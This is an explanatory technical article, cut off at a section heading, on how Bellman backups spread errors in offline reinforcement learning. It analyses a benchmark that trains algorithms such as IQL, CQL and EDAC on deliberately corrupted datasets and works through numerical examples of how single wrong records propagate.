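# How Bellman Backups Accumulate Errors in Offline Reinforcement Learning, and What Learning Curves Show of It

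## Bellman backups, offline datasets and corrupted data

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make sequences of decisions that earn a high numerical reward. Usually the program acts, observes the results, and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn to act well from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their consequences. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. Hospitals have records of real treatments but would not let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

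Most offline methods learn through the Bellman backup, an update that trains the program's estimate of how well things will go from one moment partly on its own estimate for the next. An error in one estimate can therefore pass into others. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained several offline algorithms on deliberately damaged datasets, and the scores of many of them collapsed. Through their experiments, they traced the resilience of one of the sturdier methods to the way it trains its policy, a weighted form of imitation. They traced its weakness against false next states to extreme values among its training targets. The backup produces those targets, so errors building up through it could plausibly play a part, but the collapses alone do not establish that, and there are other explanations.

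### States, returns and values

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be a list of joint angles and velocities, the action a set of torques, and the reward forward speed. A transition is one record of experience, (s, a, r, s′), and an offline dataset is a large collection of transitions.

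A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the policy. Q(s, a), the Q-function, is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. One equation ties them together:

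Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose.

### One backup, with numbers

True values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, but estimates during training do not. The Bellman backup is meant to reduce this mismatch. It takes one transition, computes a target r + γV(s′) from the current estimate of V, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target. The difference between the target and the current Q(s, a) is the temporal-difference (TD) error.

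Suppose γ is 0.9, the recorded reward is 1, the current estimate of V(s′) is 10, and the current Q(s, a) is 6. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the TD error is 4, and an update that goes halfway raises Q to 8. Now suppose that s′ is really worth 5 and is the only state that can follow. The true Q(s, a) is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the update took an estimate that was 0.5 too high and made it 2.5 too high. If V(s′) stays at 10, repeated updates move Q toward 10, where the TD error is zero but the Q error, the distance from the true value, is 4.5. A programmer can watch the TD error fall during training but can't compute the Q error from the dataset.

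Building a target from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. Algorithms compute V(s′) in different ways. Q-learning takes the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′, while actor-critic methods average Q over the actions that the current policy would choose. The textbook setting has a separate table entry for every state and action and assumes exact knowledge of the environment. Levine and colleagues recount the standard result that, in this setting, repeated backups for a fixed policy converge to the true values from any starting point, because each round shrinks the distance to them. The wrong V(s′) in the example would therefore be temporary. The proof does not cover neural networks fitted to finite data, although Levine and colleagues add that large networks do tend to converge in practice.

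Supervised learning has no counterpart to this loop. An image classifier trains on labels fixed in advance, whereas the targets in a Bellman backup change as the model's own estimates change. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, attributes the compounding of estimation biases over many steps to this difference, and also describes how it changes the requirements on the model class. With well-spread data, a supervised learner needs, roughly, a class that contains the right answer. Analyses of bootstrapped learning often also require Bellman completeness, which means that for every function in the class, the targets computed from that function are in the class too. A bigger network is therefore not automatically safer, because enlarging the class adds functions whose targets may fall outside it.

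### No second try

When an online learner overestimates an action's value, its policy picks that action, receives less reward than predicted, and collects data that lowers the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify this correction as what offline training lacks. Without it, errors can push Q-learning's targets upward even if they average to zero across actions. Suppose that ten actions missing from the data all have a true value of 5, and that their estimates scatter around 5. The highest estimate will almost certainly exceed 5, and Q-learning uses the highest estimate in its target. An actor trained to maximize Q also drifts toward overestimated actions. The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy would visit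 or choose.

Kumar and colleagues note that the backup evaluates Q only at states in the dataset, so during training the shift affects actions but not states. But if the recorded next states are wrong, the target may use the value of a state that the system never visited, and perhaps never could, so the shift can affect states too.

### Actor, critic and target network

Many of the algorithms below train two kinds of network in alternation. The critic estimates Q and learns by backups. The actor is the policy, and learns to favor actions with high estimated values. Because the critic's target depends on the critic itself, each update would shift the target as well. Programmers therefore usually compute it from a second, slower copy, the target network, which after every step takes on a small share of the critic's weights:

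copy ← (1 − α) · copy + α · critic

Yang and colleagues set α to 0.005. If the critic did not change, its copy would close about 63% of the gap between them in 200 steps. The delay steadies training, but it adds no outside information about the true values, so the copy still inherits the critic's errors.

### The recurring algorithms

Behavior cloning (BC) is the simplest baseline. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes it as supervised learning that trains a policy to mimic the actions in the dataset and ignores the reward. BC is a useful comparison because it has no Q-function and no backup, so bootstrapping cannot cause its errors.

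Conservative Q-learning (CQL; Kumar et al.) keeps the backup and adds a penalty to the critic's loss. The penalty is the average Q of the actions that the current policy favors minus the average Q of the actions in the dataset, so minimizing it lowers Q for the policy's actions and raises it for the dataset's. With a large enough weight on the penalty, the estimated value of the policy is provably no higher than its true value. The proof covers errors from having a limited sample of the real environment, but not errors from false entries in the dataset.

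EDAC, or ensemble-diversified actor-critic, trains many critics and uses their lowest estimate in the target. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) observed that the critics' estimates vary less for recorded actions than for unseen ones, because training pulls the estimates for recorded actions towards the same targets. By their approximation, using the lowest estimate amounts to subtracting about 0.6 standard deviations from the average with two critics, 1.6 with ten and 3 with 500. Without EDAC's extra loss term, which keeps the critics from becoming too alike, the method needed 500 critics on one benchmark dataset. Adding the term cut the required number to as little as a tenth. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the minimum with reducing the propagation of overestimated values through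 the backup.

In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed that training all the critics on a shared pessimistic target can make their estimates too optimistic after many backups. They ran 1,000 small random simulations, excluded those liable to diverge, and found that the intended penalty became a bonus somewhere in 221 of them. Their alternative, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), trains each critic on a target from its own target network. It applies pessimism afterwards, when the actor maximizes the critics' average minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

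Implicit Q-learning (IQL) needs more space, because Robust IQL modifies it directly. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, wanted to improve on the recorded behavior without ever evaluating an unrecorded action. The method is still in use; *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) applies it to robots. It minimizes three losses, each an average over the dataset. The loss for Q is an ordinary squared error:

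(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The loss for V is a lopsided squared error, which makes V an *expectile* of the Q-values of recorded actions:

w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ otherwise

With τ = 0.5, differences above and below V have equal weight, and V is the mean. If the data for a state contains two equally common actions with Q-values of 0 and 10, V is 5. At τ = 0.7, the setting that Yang and colleagues use, V satisfies 0.7 × (10 − V) = 0.3 × V, so V is 7. At τ = 0.9, it is 9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action, so the algorithm approximates Q-learning's maximum without evaluating actions outside the data.

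The third loss trains the policy by advantage-weighted imitation:

−exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s)

This is weighted behavior cloning. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how far an action's value exceeds the state's reference value, and β sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. At β = 3, raising an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20. Kostrikov and colleagues print the loss without the minus sign that minimization requires; *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) includes it.

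Kostrikov and colleagues learn V separately because applying the expectile to the whole target would make a mediocre action look good if it once happened to lead to a good state. With two losses, V leans towards better actions while Q still averages over their outcomes. IQL also trains two Q-functions and uses the lower value when fitting V and the policy. The policy does not affect the learned values. IQL therefore avoids unseen actions, but it still bootstraps, because the target for Q includes IQL's own estimate, V(s′), at whatever next state the dataset records.

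### Four ways to damage a record

Each of the four items in a transition can be wrong. The earlier record has a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. If the estimate V(s′) = 10 is correct this time, the correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

A wrong reward shifts the target by exactly the size of the error. For example, if the discounted value of the next state is 9 and the dataset records a reward of −1 instead of 1, the target is 8 instead of 10.

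The literature calls a wrong next state dynamics corruption, because the environment then seems to follow different laws of motion. The error shifts the target by γ times the difference between the values of the recorded and true next states. If noise turns s′ into a state that looks like a fall, with a value of 0, the target drops from 10 to 1. The size of the shift depends both on how far the recorded state moved and on how steeply V varies. At γ = 0.99, values can be up to 100 times as large as rewards, so a wrong next state can do more damage than a reward error of ordinary size.

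Corrupting a state s to ŝ leaves the Bellman target unchanged but attaches it to the wrong state, so the critic learns that action a in ŝ leads to an outcome that in fact followed from s. An imitating policy learns to perform a in ŝ. If the action is corrupted instead, the critic attaches the target to an action that nobody took, and an imitating policy learns to copy that action. Only these two kinds of corruption can affect behavior cloning, because its loss contains neither r nor s′.

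Yang and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory. For each record i, ζᵢ bounds how far the false reward and next state can move the backed-up value, and ζ′ᵢ bounds how far the false states and actions distort the frequencies of actions in the data. Their total corruption level is the sum of 2ζᵢ + log ζ′ᵢ over all records. Because only the logarithm of ζ′ᵢ counts, their guarantee for IQL weakens less under large distortions of that kind than under large errors in the target. In training, the distinction becomes less clear after the first update, because an update to the wrong state or action changes Q, which is then used to compute later targets.

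Experimenters describe corruption by its rate, the share of transitions changed, and its scale, the size of each change. The changes may be random noise or adversarial, meaning chosen to do harm. Yang and colleagues point to noisy sensors, mistakes by data collectors, and malicious tampering as sources of corruption outside the laboratory. They also mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Annotators may corrupt the rewards by scoring harmful responses higher, whether by accident or on purpose. In Levine and colleagues' medical example, a mistyped dose would be a wrong action.

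A faulty sensor does not fit neatly into one of the four categories. Consecutive transitions from one recording share a state, since the s′ of one is the s of the next, so a single bad reading would normally appear twice. It would corrupt the target in the first transition's backup and the state whose value is updated in the second's. Yang and colleagues corrupt the two entries independently, which lets them study each kind of damage separately but removes a link that a real sensor fault would preserve.

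## The corrupted-data benchmark and its collapsing learning curves

Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Walker2d, a two-legged walker; and Hopper, a single leg that jumps. For each robot, they used the "medium-replay" dataset from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Soft actor-critic, an online algorithm, collected this data while it was still learning, so the dataset mixes clumsy early attempts with more competent later ones. They considered this closer to real records than data from a finished policy.

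In the main runs they damaged one kind of entry at a time, in 30% of the transitions and at scale 1. Four kinds of entry on three robots make 12 settings, and they ran all 12 with random damage and again with adversarial damage. Each algorithm trained for 3 million steps on batches of 256 transitions. To evaluate a policy, they ran it for 10 episodes of at most 1,000 steps in an undamaged simulator and averaged the returns. They repeated everything with four random seeds. Nothing interferes with the policy during a test, so a low score reflects what it learned. They report normalized scores:

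100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A score near 0 therefore means that 3 million steps of training left the policy no better than random actions.

Besides BC, EDAC, MSG, CQL and IQL, they tested SQL (sparse Q-learning), which, like IQL, learns values only from recorded actions. They also tested their own method, Robust IQL (RIQL), a version of IQL with normalized states, a loss less sensitive to extreme targets, and a larger set of Q-functions.

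### The corruption rules

Random corruption adds noise to states, actions and next states but replaces rewards. Adversarial corruption starts with an EDAC agent trained on clean data and uses its policy, π_p, and the average of its critics, Q_p, to find harmful changes.

| Damaged entry | Random rule | Adversarial rule |
|---|---|---|
| State | ŝ = s + λ · std(s) | the ŝ that minimizes Q_p(ŝ, a) |
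| Action | â = a + λ · std(a) | the â that minimizes Q_p(s, â) |
| Reward | r̂ drawn uniformly from −30ε to 30ε | r̂ = −ε · r |
| Next state | ŝ′ = s′ + λ · std(s′) | the ŝ′ that minimizes Q_p(ŝ′, π_p(ŝ′)) |

Here ε is the scale, std is the standard deviation of each coordinate over the whole dataset, and λ contains one random number per coordinate, each drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. The adversarial search takes 100 gradient steps of size 0.01, clipping the result after each step to keep every coordinate within ε standard deviations of its original value.

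At scale 1, a uniform draw between −1 and 1 moves each coordinate by half a standard deviation on average. But the coordinates move independently, so the result can be a combination of joint angles and speeds that the robot never reaches. The reward rule is deliberately much harsher, because Yang and colleagues had noticed that small random errors in the rewards did little harm to offline algorithms.

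Random noise in next states can raise or lower the value of the recorded state, so some of the errors may cancel. The adversarial rule always searches for low-value next states, so its errors all point the same way and cannot cancel as backups accumulate them. For rewards, "adversarial" is a misleading name, because at scale 1 the rule only flips the reward's sign. SQL scored higher with flipped rewards than with random ones on all three robots, and on Walker2d EDAC averaged 57.3 with flipped rewards and 4.3 with random ones.

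### Final scores

| Algorithm | Random: average score | Random: average drop | Adversarial: average score | Adversarial: average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

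The drops are relative to the same algorithm's scores on clean data. BC's 0.4% drop overstates its robustness, because damage to rewards or next states, which accounts for six of the 12 settings, cannot affect it. Yang and colleagues list the same BC scores for both kinds of damage: 35.8 on HalfCheetah, 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper. These are in effect its clean scores. Measured against them, BC's average drop in the other six settings is about 1% under random damage and 27% under adversarial damage. BC also starts from a lower clean average, about 24. IQL scores far higher than that even after losing almost a third of its performance to random damage.

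Some of RIQL's 16-point lead over IQL under random damage may come from tuning. RIQL's three extra settings were chosen from 24 combinations, separately for each robot and kind of damage, while IQL's two main settings stayed fixed throughout. This tuning doesn't affect the comparison among the other algorithms.

The overall averages also hide how much depends on which entry is wrong. Under random damage, the averages over the three robots are:

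| Damaged entry | BC | EDAC | MSG | CQL | SQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 57.6 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 57.6 |

EDAC loses more than two-thirds of its performance overall, but it has the best score of all when the actions are wrong. When the states or next states are wrong, it retains essentially nothing it learned by the end of training. The next-state row is consistent with false targets doing the damage, since a false next state enters the target directly. The state row fits less well, because a false state leaves the target of its own transition unchanged, yet EDAC, MSG and SQL all end close to zero. False targets in the damaged records cannot explain that row by themselves,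 although a critic that has learned a value for the wrong state may still spread the error through later backups.

Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of damage. On Walker2d they tried rates from 0 to 50%, and EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive at 10% when the states, rewards or next states were damaged. Doubling the scale of random damage on Walker2d and Hopper hardly affected IQL, whose average over those eight settings went from 47.6 to 46.6. Doubling the scale of adversarial damage lowered IQL's average from 33.5 to 20.8. In another experiment they damaged all four entries, choosing the transitions for each entry independently. At a rate of 20% per entry, this leaves about 41% of transitions intact. EDAC and MSG again did badly, while CQL nearly matched IQL.

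The ranking also depends on the data. With "medium-expert" datasets, in which half the data comes from expert demonstrations, IQL averages 81.5 under random damage, BC 69.3 and EDAC 19.4. BC's steadiness does not help in AntMaze, a set of harder tasks in which a robot must find its way through a maze and rewards are sparse. BC and EDAC score 0.0 there in every setting, while IQL averages 19.4 and RIQL 34.5.

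### Hopper with false next states

On Hopper, IQL scores 76.3 with randomly corrupted actions, 69.7 with corrupted rewards, and 52.0 with corrupted states. With corrupted next states, it scores 1.3, while BC scores 19.5.

The corruption leaves every state and action correct, so IQL and BC have the same examples to imitate. Yang and colleagues use a version of IQL with a deterministic policy, because stochastic policies generally did worse on corrupted data. Like BC, IQL imitates the recorded actions, but it weights them by the learned values. On Hopper, this weighting made imitation much worse than it would have been without values, so the problem lies in value learning. The comparison doesn't show whether the values went wrong because each false next state spoiled its own target or because errors built up over many rounds of backups.

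False next states also do not ruin every method that bootstraps. In the same Hopper setting, SQL and RIQL, which both learn by backups, score 24.3 and 51.5. IQL averages 69.7 on the medium-expert version of Hopper with the same kind of damage, though its scores vary widely between seeds. On the other two robots, random damage to the next states lowers IQL to about BC's level: 36.7 against 35.8 on HalfCheetah, and 17.7 against 16.0 on Walker2d. Under adversarial damage to the next states, IQL falls below BC on all three robots.

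### The learning curves

EDAC's score of −0.1 on Walker2d with false next states, measured after 3 million training steps, could come from a policy that never learned to walk or from one that walked well for a million steps and then lost the ability. Learning curves, which plot test scores against training steps, can distinguish these cases. An appendix to the paper has two sets of curves, one for random and one for adversarial damage, each with separate panels for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper.

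Yang and colleagues describe the curves in general terms, writing that RIQL reaches top-level scores with "remarkable learning stability", while other baselines "can experience significant performance degradation during training". Degradation during training implies that at least some runs rose before they fell. Their description leaves out which algorithms fell, which robots and kinds of damage were involved, and at which step the decline began.

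The final scores at least show roughly where the curves end. On HalfCheetah with random damage, EDAC and MSG finish near zero with false states and with false next states, and SQL finishes at 4.1 with false states. BC, IQL and RIQL finish above 20 there with every kind of damage. On Walker2d, EDAC, MSG and SQL finish near zero with false states, as do EDAC and CQL with false next states. EDAC also finishes at 4.3 with random rewards. On Hopper, EDAC finishes below 3 with every kind of damage except damaged actions, where it scores 100.8. CQL and IQL finish near zero there only with false next states.

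Adversarial corruption produces more of these low final scores on HalfCheetah, where CQL finishes below zero with corrupted actions, rewards and next states. On Walker2d, corrupted next states leave every method except BC and RIQL below 5. On Hopper, they leave EDAC, MSG, CQL and IQL below 2, while SQL finishes at 18.9 and BC at 19.5. BC and RIQL never finish below 5 in either set, although BC comes close, at 5.4, with adversarially corrupted actions on Walker2d.

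These final scores are averages over four seeds, and in some cases the runs differ widely. The reported spread is 33.2 for EDAC's 57.3 on Walker2d with flipped rewards, and 21.1 for RIQL's 65.7 on Hopper with adversarial next states. An average curve can look smooth even though one run collapsed, or fall because of a single seed.

### The postulate

Yang and colleagues offer a one-sentence explanation for the falling curves. They "postulate" that the Bellman backup, by its nature, "can accumulate errors along the trajectory throughout the training process", especially when the data is corrupted. They add that RIQL can effectively defend against this effect.

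The sentence claims that an error at one state reaches the states that lead to it ("along the trajectory") and that the total error keeps growing as updates continue ("throughout the training process"). The appendix does not measure accumulated error to support either claim. An experimenter could do so by stopping training at several points, running the current policy from selected states in the simulator, and comparing the returns with the critic's estimates. If the postulate is right, the gap should widen before or during the fall in test scores and spread from the damaged transitions to earlier ones.

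The closest evidence of errors building up through backups is in the main part of the paper, where Yang and colleagues compared ordinary IQL, which uses the lower of two Q-values, with a version that has only one Q-function. On Hopper with corrupted next states, taking the minimum persistently lowered the value estimates until they became hugely negative, and the single-Q version got better returns. If each drop in the estimates caused further drops, this would be a real case of such accumulation. But the plot shows average Q-values, not how far they are from the true values. It also covers only IQL on Hopper with one kind of corruption, and the single-Q version also learns by backups. The fault there seems to lie in the combination of bootstrapping, extreme targets and a minimum that always biases the estimates downward.

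Their evidence on extreme targets comes only from the end of training. They collected 2,048 samples after 3 million steps and found that false next states had given the targets a much heavier-tailed distribution than clean data or false rewards did. These samples cannot show whether the extreme values were there from the start or grew over time. The postulate remains a reasonable guess, but they did not test the cause of the curves in this experiment.

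### Separate errors in shared states

The decision to corrupt s and s′ independently also bears on the postulate. Yang and colleagues defend this decision partly on practical grounds, since offline learning programs commonly load four-part records into memory, where a fault or an attacker could change any entry without changing the others. Independent corruption also matches a theoretical model of contamination that allows arbitrary changes to each record. They acknowledge that it leaves out datasets that store each state only once, where one wrong entry would damage two transitions.

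The difference could matter a good deal for IQL. IQL fits V only at the recorded starting states, which are all correct when only the next states are corrupted. V(ŝ′) is then an estimate for a state on which V was never directly trained, and it enters the target every time the transition is sampled. If the same corrupted state also appeared as the next transition's starting state, IQL would at least train V there, using the action recorded at that point. The benchmark may therefore exaggerate the harm that corrupted next states do through untrained values, though a shared error would also add the harm of corrupted starting states.

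Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, restored the link between each next state and the following step's state by storing whole trajectories, so only states, actions and rewards can be corrupted independently. They kept the 30% corruption rate and scale of 1 and tested the same three robots, with both the full medium-replay datasets and only 10% of the trajectories. Most offline methods again lost much of their performance, especially with the smaller datasets, so the vulnerability does not come only from corrupting next states independently. The Hopper comparison between IQL and BC remains useful because it separates the effect of false next states from that of false starting states, which this design cannot do.

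Other researchers have reused the benchmark's rules. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) reports scores for 12 settings with one kind of random damage each, and for several kinds at once. EDAC, MSG and CQL again degrade under the simultaneous damage. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) compares IQL with a modified version on HalfCheetah, with states corrupted at several rates and scales. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies the same random noise to states and next states before a further online training phase.

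These results are better evidence of the algorithms' vulnerability than of the shape of the original curves. *Response to Reviewer snRz* compares another offline algorithm, PARS, with EDAC, CQL, IQL and RIQL under random reward damage, but it copies the four older algorithms' scores from an earlier paper rather than rerunning them. Readers can check the curves directly, because Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) have published their code. It includes programs for RIQL, IQL, CQL, EDAC and MSG, and its default settings are the 30% rate and scale 1 of the main experiments.

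## How one wrong record spreads along a trajectory

Yang and colleagues postulate that errors travel back along trajectories and keep building up during training. A small table of values, with one entry for each state-action pair, is enough to examine both claims. Each round of backups recalculates every entry from the previous round's entries, with a fixed policy and γ = 0.99. Without a neural network, errors can spread between entries only through the backup, not through similarity between states.

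### Why the total levels off

Exact backups shrink the largest error in the Q table, which we call e. The target for each entry is the reward plus γ times an average of next entries. If the reward and the next states are correct, any error in the target comes from those next entries. Each of them is off by at most e, so their average is too, and multiplying by γ means the target is off by at most γe.

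Now suppose that every round also adds a new error of at most ε to each entry. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives rounding, an approximate model of the values and estimates from samples as possible sources of such errors. Wrong records are another. The largest error then obeys

eₖ₊₁ ≤ γeₖ + ε

If the table starts out correct, the error is at most ε after one round, ε + γε after two, and after k rounds

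ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = ε(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

After k rounds, any error in the starting values has shrunk to γᵏ times its original size. New errors of up to ε per round accumulate towards a limit of ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. Their total can reach 9.6ε after 10 rounds, 63ε after 100 and 99ε after 500. Each round adds less to this total than the one before, with the 100th adding at most 0.37ε and the 500th less than 0.01ε.

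*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives the same formula for approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. It also bounds the return lost by acting on the faulty values. In the long run, this bound is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the accumulated error, or 19,800 times the error at γ = 0.99, which is too loose to predict much about how a robot will perform.

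The 100ε is also only a ceiling. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, give an exact relation:

Δ(s, a) = ε(s, a) + γ E[Δ(s′, a′)]

The local error ε(s, a) is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds a target computed with the environment's true rewards and transitions. Along a single trajectory, the Q error Δ is the discounted sum of these local errors, ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …, just as a return is the discounted sum of rewards. Local errors add up when they have the same sign and cancel when their signs differ. If γ = 0.99 and the largest local error is 1, the largest Q error can therefore be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

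These local errors can't be computed from the corrupted dataset alone. Even with clean data, the mismatch between estimates and recorded targets is a poor guide to the Q error. Fujimoto and colleagues compared directly minimizing this mismatch with repeatedly fitting fixed targets. Direct minimization produced the smaller mismatch but the larger value error, even when the policy being evaluated had collected the data.

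### A wrong reward

If one recorded reward in a long chain of states, each leading to the next, is 30 too high, the first backup makes the Q-value of that transition 30 too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second makes the Q-value of the transition before it 0.99 × 30 = 29.7 too high, and each further round carries the error back one more step. After 101 rounds it reaches the transition 100 steps earlier, where it still adds 30 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 11. The error halves every 69 steps and falls below 1 only after 339. Test episodes in the benchmark last up to 1,000 steps, so one bad reward could noticeably change the values over a third of a full-length episode.

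This is the "along the trajectory" part of the postulate. The error at an earlier state grows during training only until the effect of the wrong record has fully reached that state. After that it stays the same size, because the record supplies the same wrong reward in every round. In an environment with branches, the error is also multiplied by the probability of reaching the bad transition. If only one path in ten from the earlier state leads there, the error of 11 becomes 1.1.

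Many bad rewards partly cancel. Suppose, as in the benchmark's random rule, that draws from between −30 and 30 replace 30% of the rewards, and that each transition appears in the data once. Leave the true rewards aside for the moment. A uniform draw from that range has a variance of 60²/12 = 300, so the error per transition has a variance of 0.3 × 300 = 90 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. The errors are independent, so their variances add, with weights of γ² per step:

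90 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 90/(1 − γ²) ≈ 4,523

The standard deviation of the value error is the square root of this, about 67. That is very large for a robot that earns 1 per step forever, whose true value is 100, but it is far below the ceiling of 3,000 for errors of up to 30 each. Because the errors are independent, the backups multiply their standard deviation by about 7 instead of 100.

The replacements average zero, so once the true rewards are included, a recorded reward is on average 70% of the true one. Every value therefore shrinks by 30% in expectation, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The benchmark's "adversarial" rule flips the sign of 30% of the rewards at scale 1, so the average recorded reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 40% of the true one, and the ranking again stays the same. This may partly explain why flipped rewards did less harm than the name "adversarial" suggests.

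The figure of 67 also depends on each transition appearing only once in the data. If the data contain n separately corrupted records for every state and action, the table averages their targets and the standard deviation falls to 67/√n, which is 21 for ten records and 6.7 for 100. Che gives the same 1/√n scaling for uncertainty in tables. The records have to be separate because sampling one corrupted record a thousand times during training only repeats the same wrong reward. In the benchmark, a robot's exact state almost never recurs, so any averaging depends on the network giving similar states similar values. Che adds that more data does not help when the model cannot represent its own targets, since that error is not noise.

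### A wrong next state

Now take a chain of ten steps that pays 1 per step, starts at s₀ and ends at s₁₀. The true value of s₀ is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56. Change one record, so that the step from s₅ leads to s₀ instead of s₆. The data now contain a loop of six steps, each paying 1, with no way out. Starting from a table of zeros, the value of s₀ develops as follows:

| Rounds of backups | Correct data | One false next state |
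|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| 50 | 9.56 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 9.56 | 63.4 |
| 200 | 9.56 | 86.6 |
| 500 | 9.56 | 99.3 |

With the false record, the value of s₀ tends to 100. After ten rounds it is exactly right, so an experimenter who checked only s₀ would find nothing wrong. But the value of s₅ is already 9.56 instead of 4.90. States s₆ to s₉ keep their correct values throughout, because they come after the false record and errors only travel backwards.

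Here, unlike in the reward example, one fixed mistake in the data produces an error that grows over training, because the error in the target depends on the current estimates. If the table starts with the correct values, the false link first raises the target for s₅ by 0.99 × (9.56 − 3.94), or about 5.6. That excess moves back to s₀ over the next five rounds, and the false link then feeds it into the target for s₅ again. The target ends up 95 too high. The growth stops because the data, including the false link, still describe a consistent, though imaginary, environment, and no policy can be worth more than 100 when the reward is 1 per step. An error can grow without limit only with something this tabular example lacks, such as a network that generalizes between states.

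A false link creates a loop only if it leads to a state from which the trajectory returns to the start of the link. If the false record had led from s₅ forward to s₉, the value of s₀ would have settled at 6.79 within ten rounds. Averaging over several records also reduces the error. If three of ten separate records of the step from s₅ lead to s₀ and the other seven correctly lead to s₆, the value of s₀ settles at 11.8 instead of 100.

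That relief is limited to a case where a single step is corrupted. The benchmark corrupts 30% of the next states at every step. Imagine a robot that walks forever and earns 1 per step, with many records for every state. Let V be the value of a recorded state and U the value that the model assigns to a corrupted one. Then

V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.7V + 0.3U), which gives V ≈ 3.3 + 0.97U

A share of 30% per backup becomes a weight of 97% because an estimate with a horizon of 100 steps applies the corrupted share repeatedly. V therefore depends almost entirely on U, which the data may not determine. A tabular method never updates the entry for a state from which no record starts. If that entry begins at zero, it stays there, and V comes out at 3.3 instead of 100. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a minimal version of this problem in which the only record is a transition with a reward of zero. Its true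 value is zero, but any other value also fits the Bellman equation exactly, provided the value of the unrecorded next state is 1/γ times as large.

A neural network would estimate U from similar recorded states instead of leaving it at its starting value, so the error would depend on how similar those states are. Suppose U is always 1 lower than the value of the correct next state. Each backup is then 0.3 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.297 too low, and by the ε/(1 − γ) formula V settles about 30 below its true value of 100. The adversarial rule is closer to this one-sided case than random noise is, because random errors may partly cancel.

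Both chains are illustrations, not models of the benchmark. Exact loops should be rare, because random noise will seldom turn a next state into a copy of an earlier state in the same trajectory. A network could produce an approximate loop by giving a corrupted state nearly the same value as an earlier one, but nobody has shown that this happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

The learner also can't easily detect and discard such records. Che describes a related problem, "spurious data", which are records of situations that no policy could ever reach, such as a cleaning robot appearing on a shelf. The algorithm can't identify the robot's position as impossible, so those records distort its values. In theory, one remedy is to learn from complete trajectories that a real policy produced. Independently corrupted next states violate that condition, because the next state in a corrupted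 record no longer matches the state in the record that follows.

### How maxima and minima turn noise into bias

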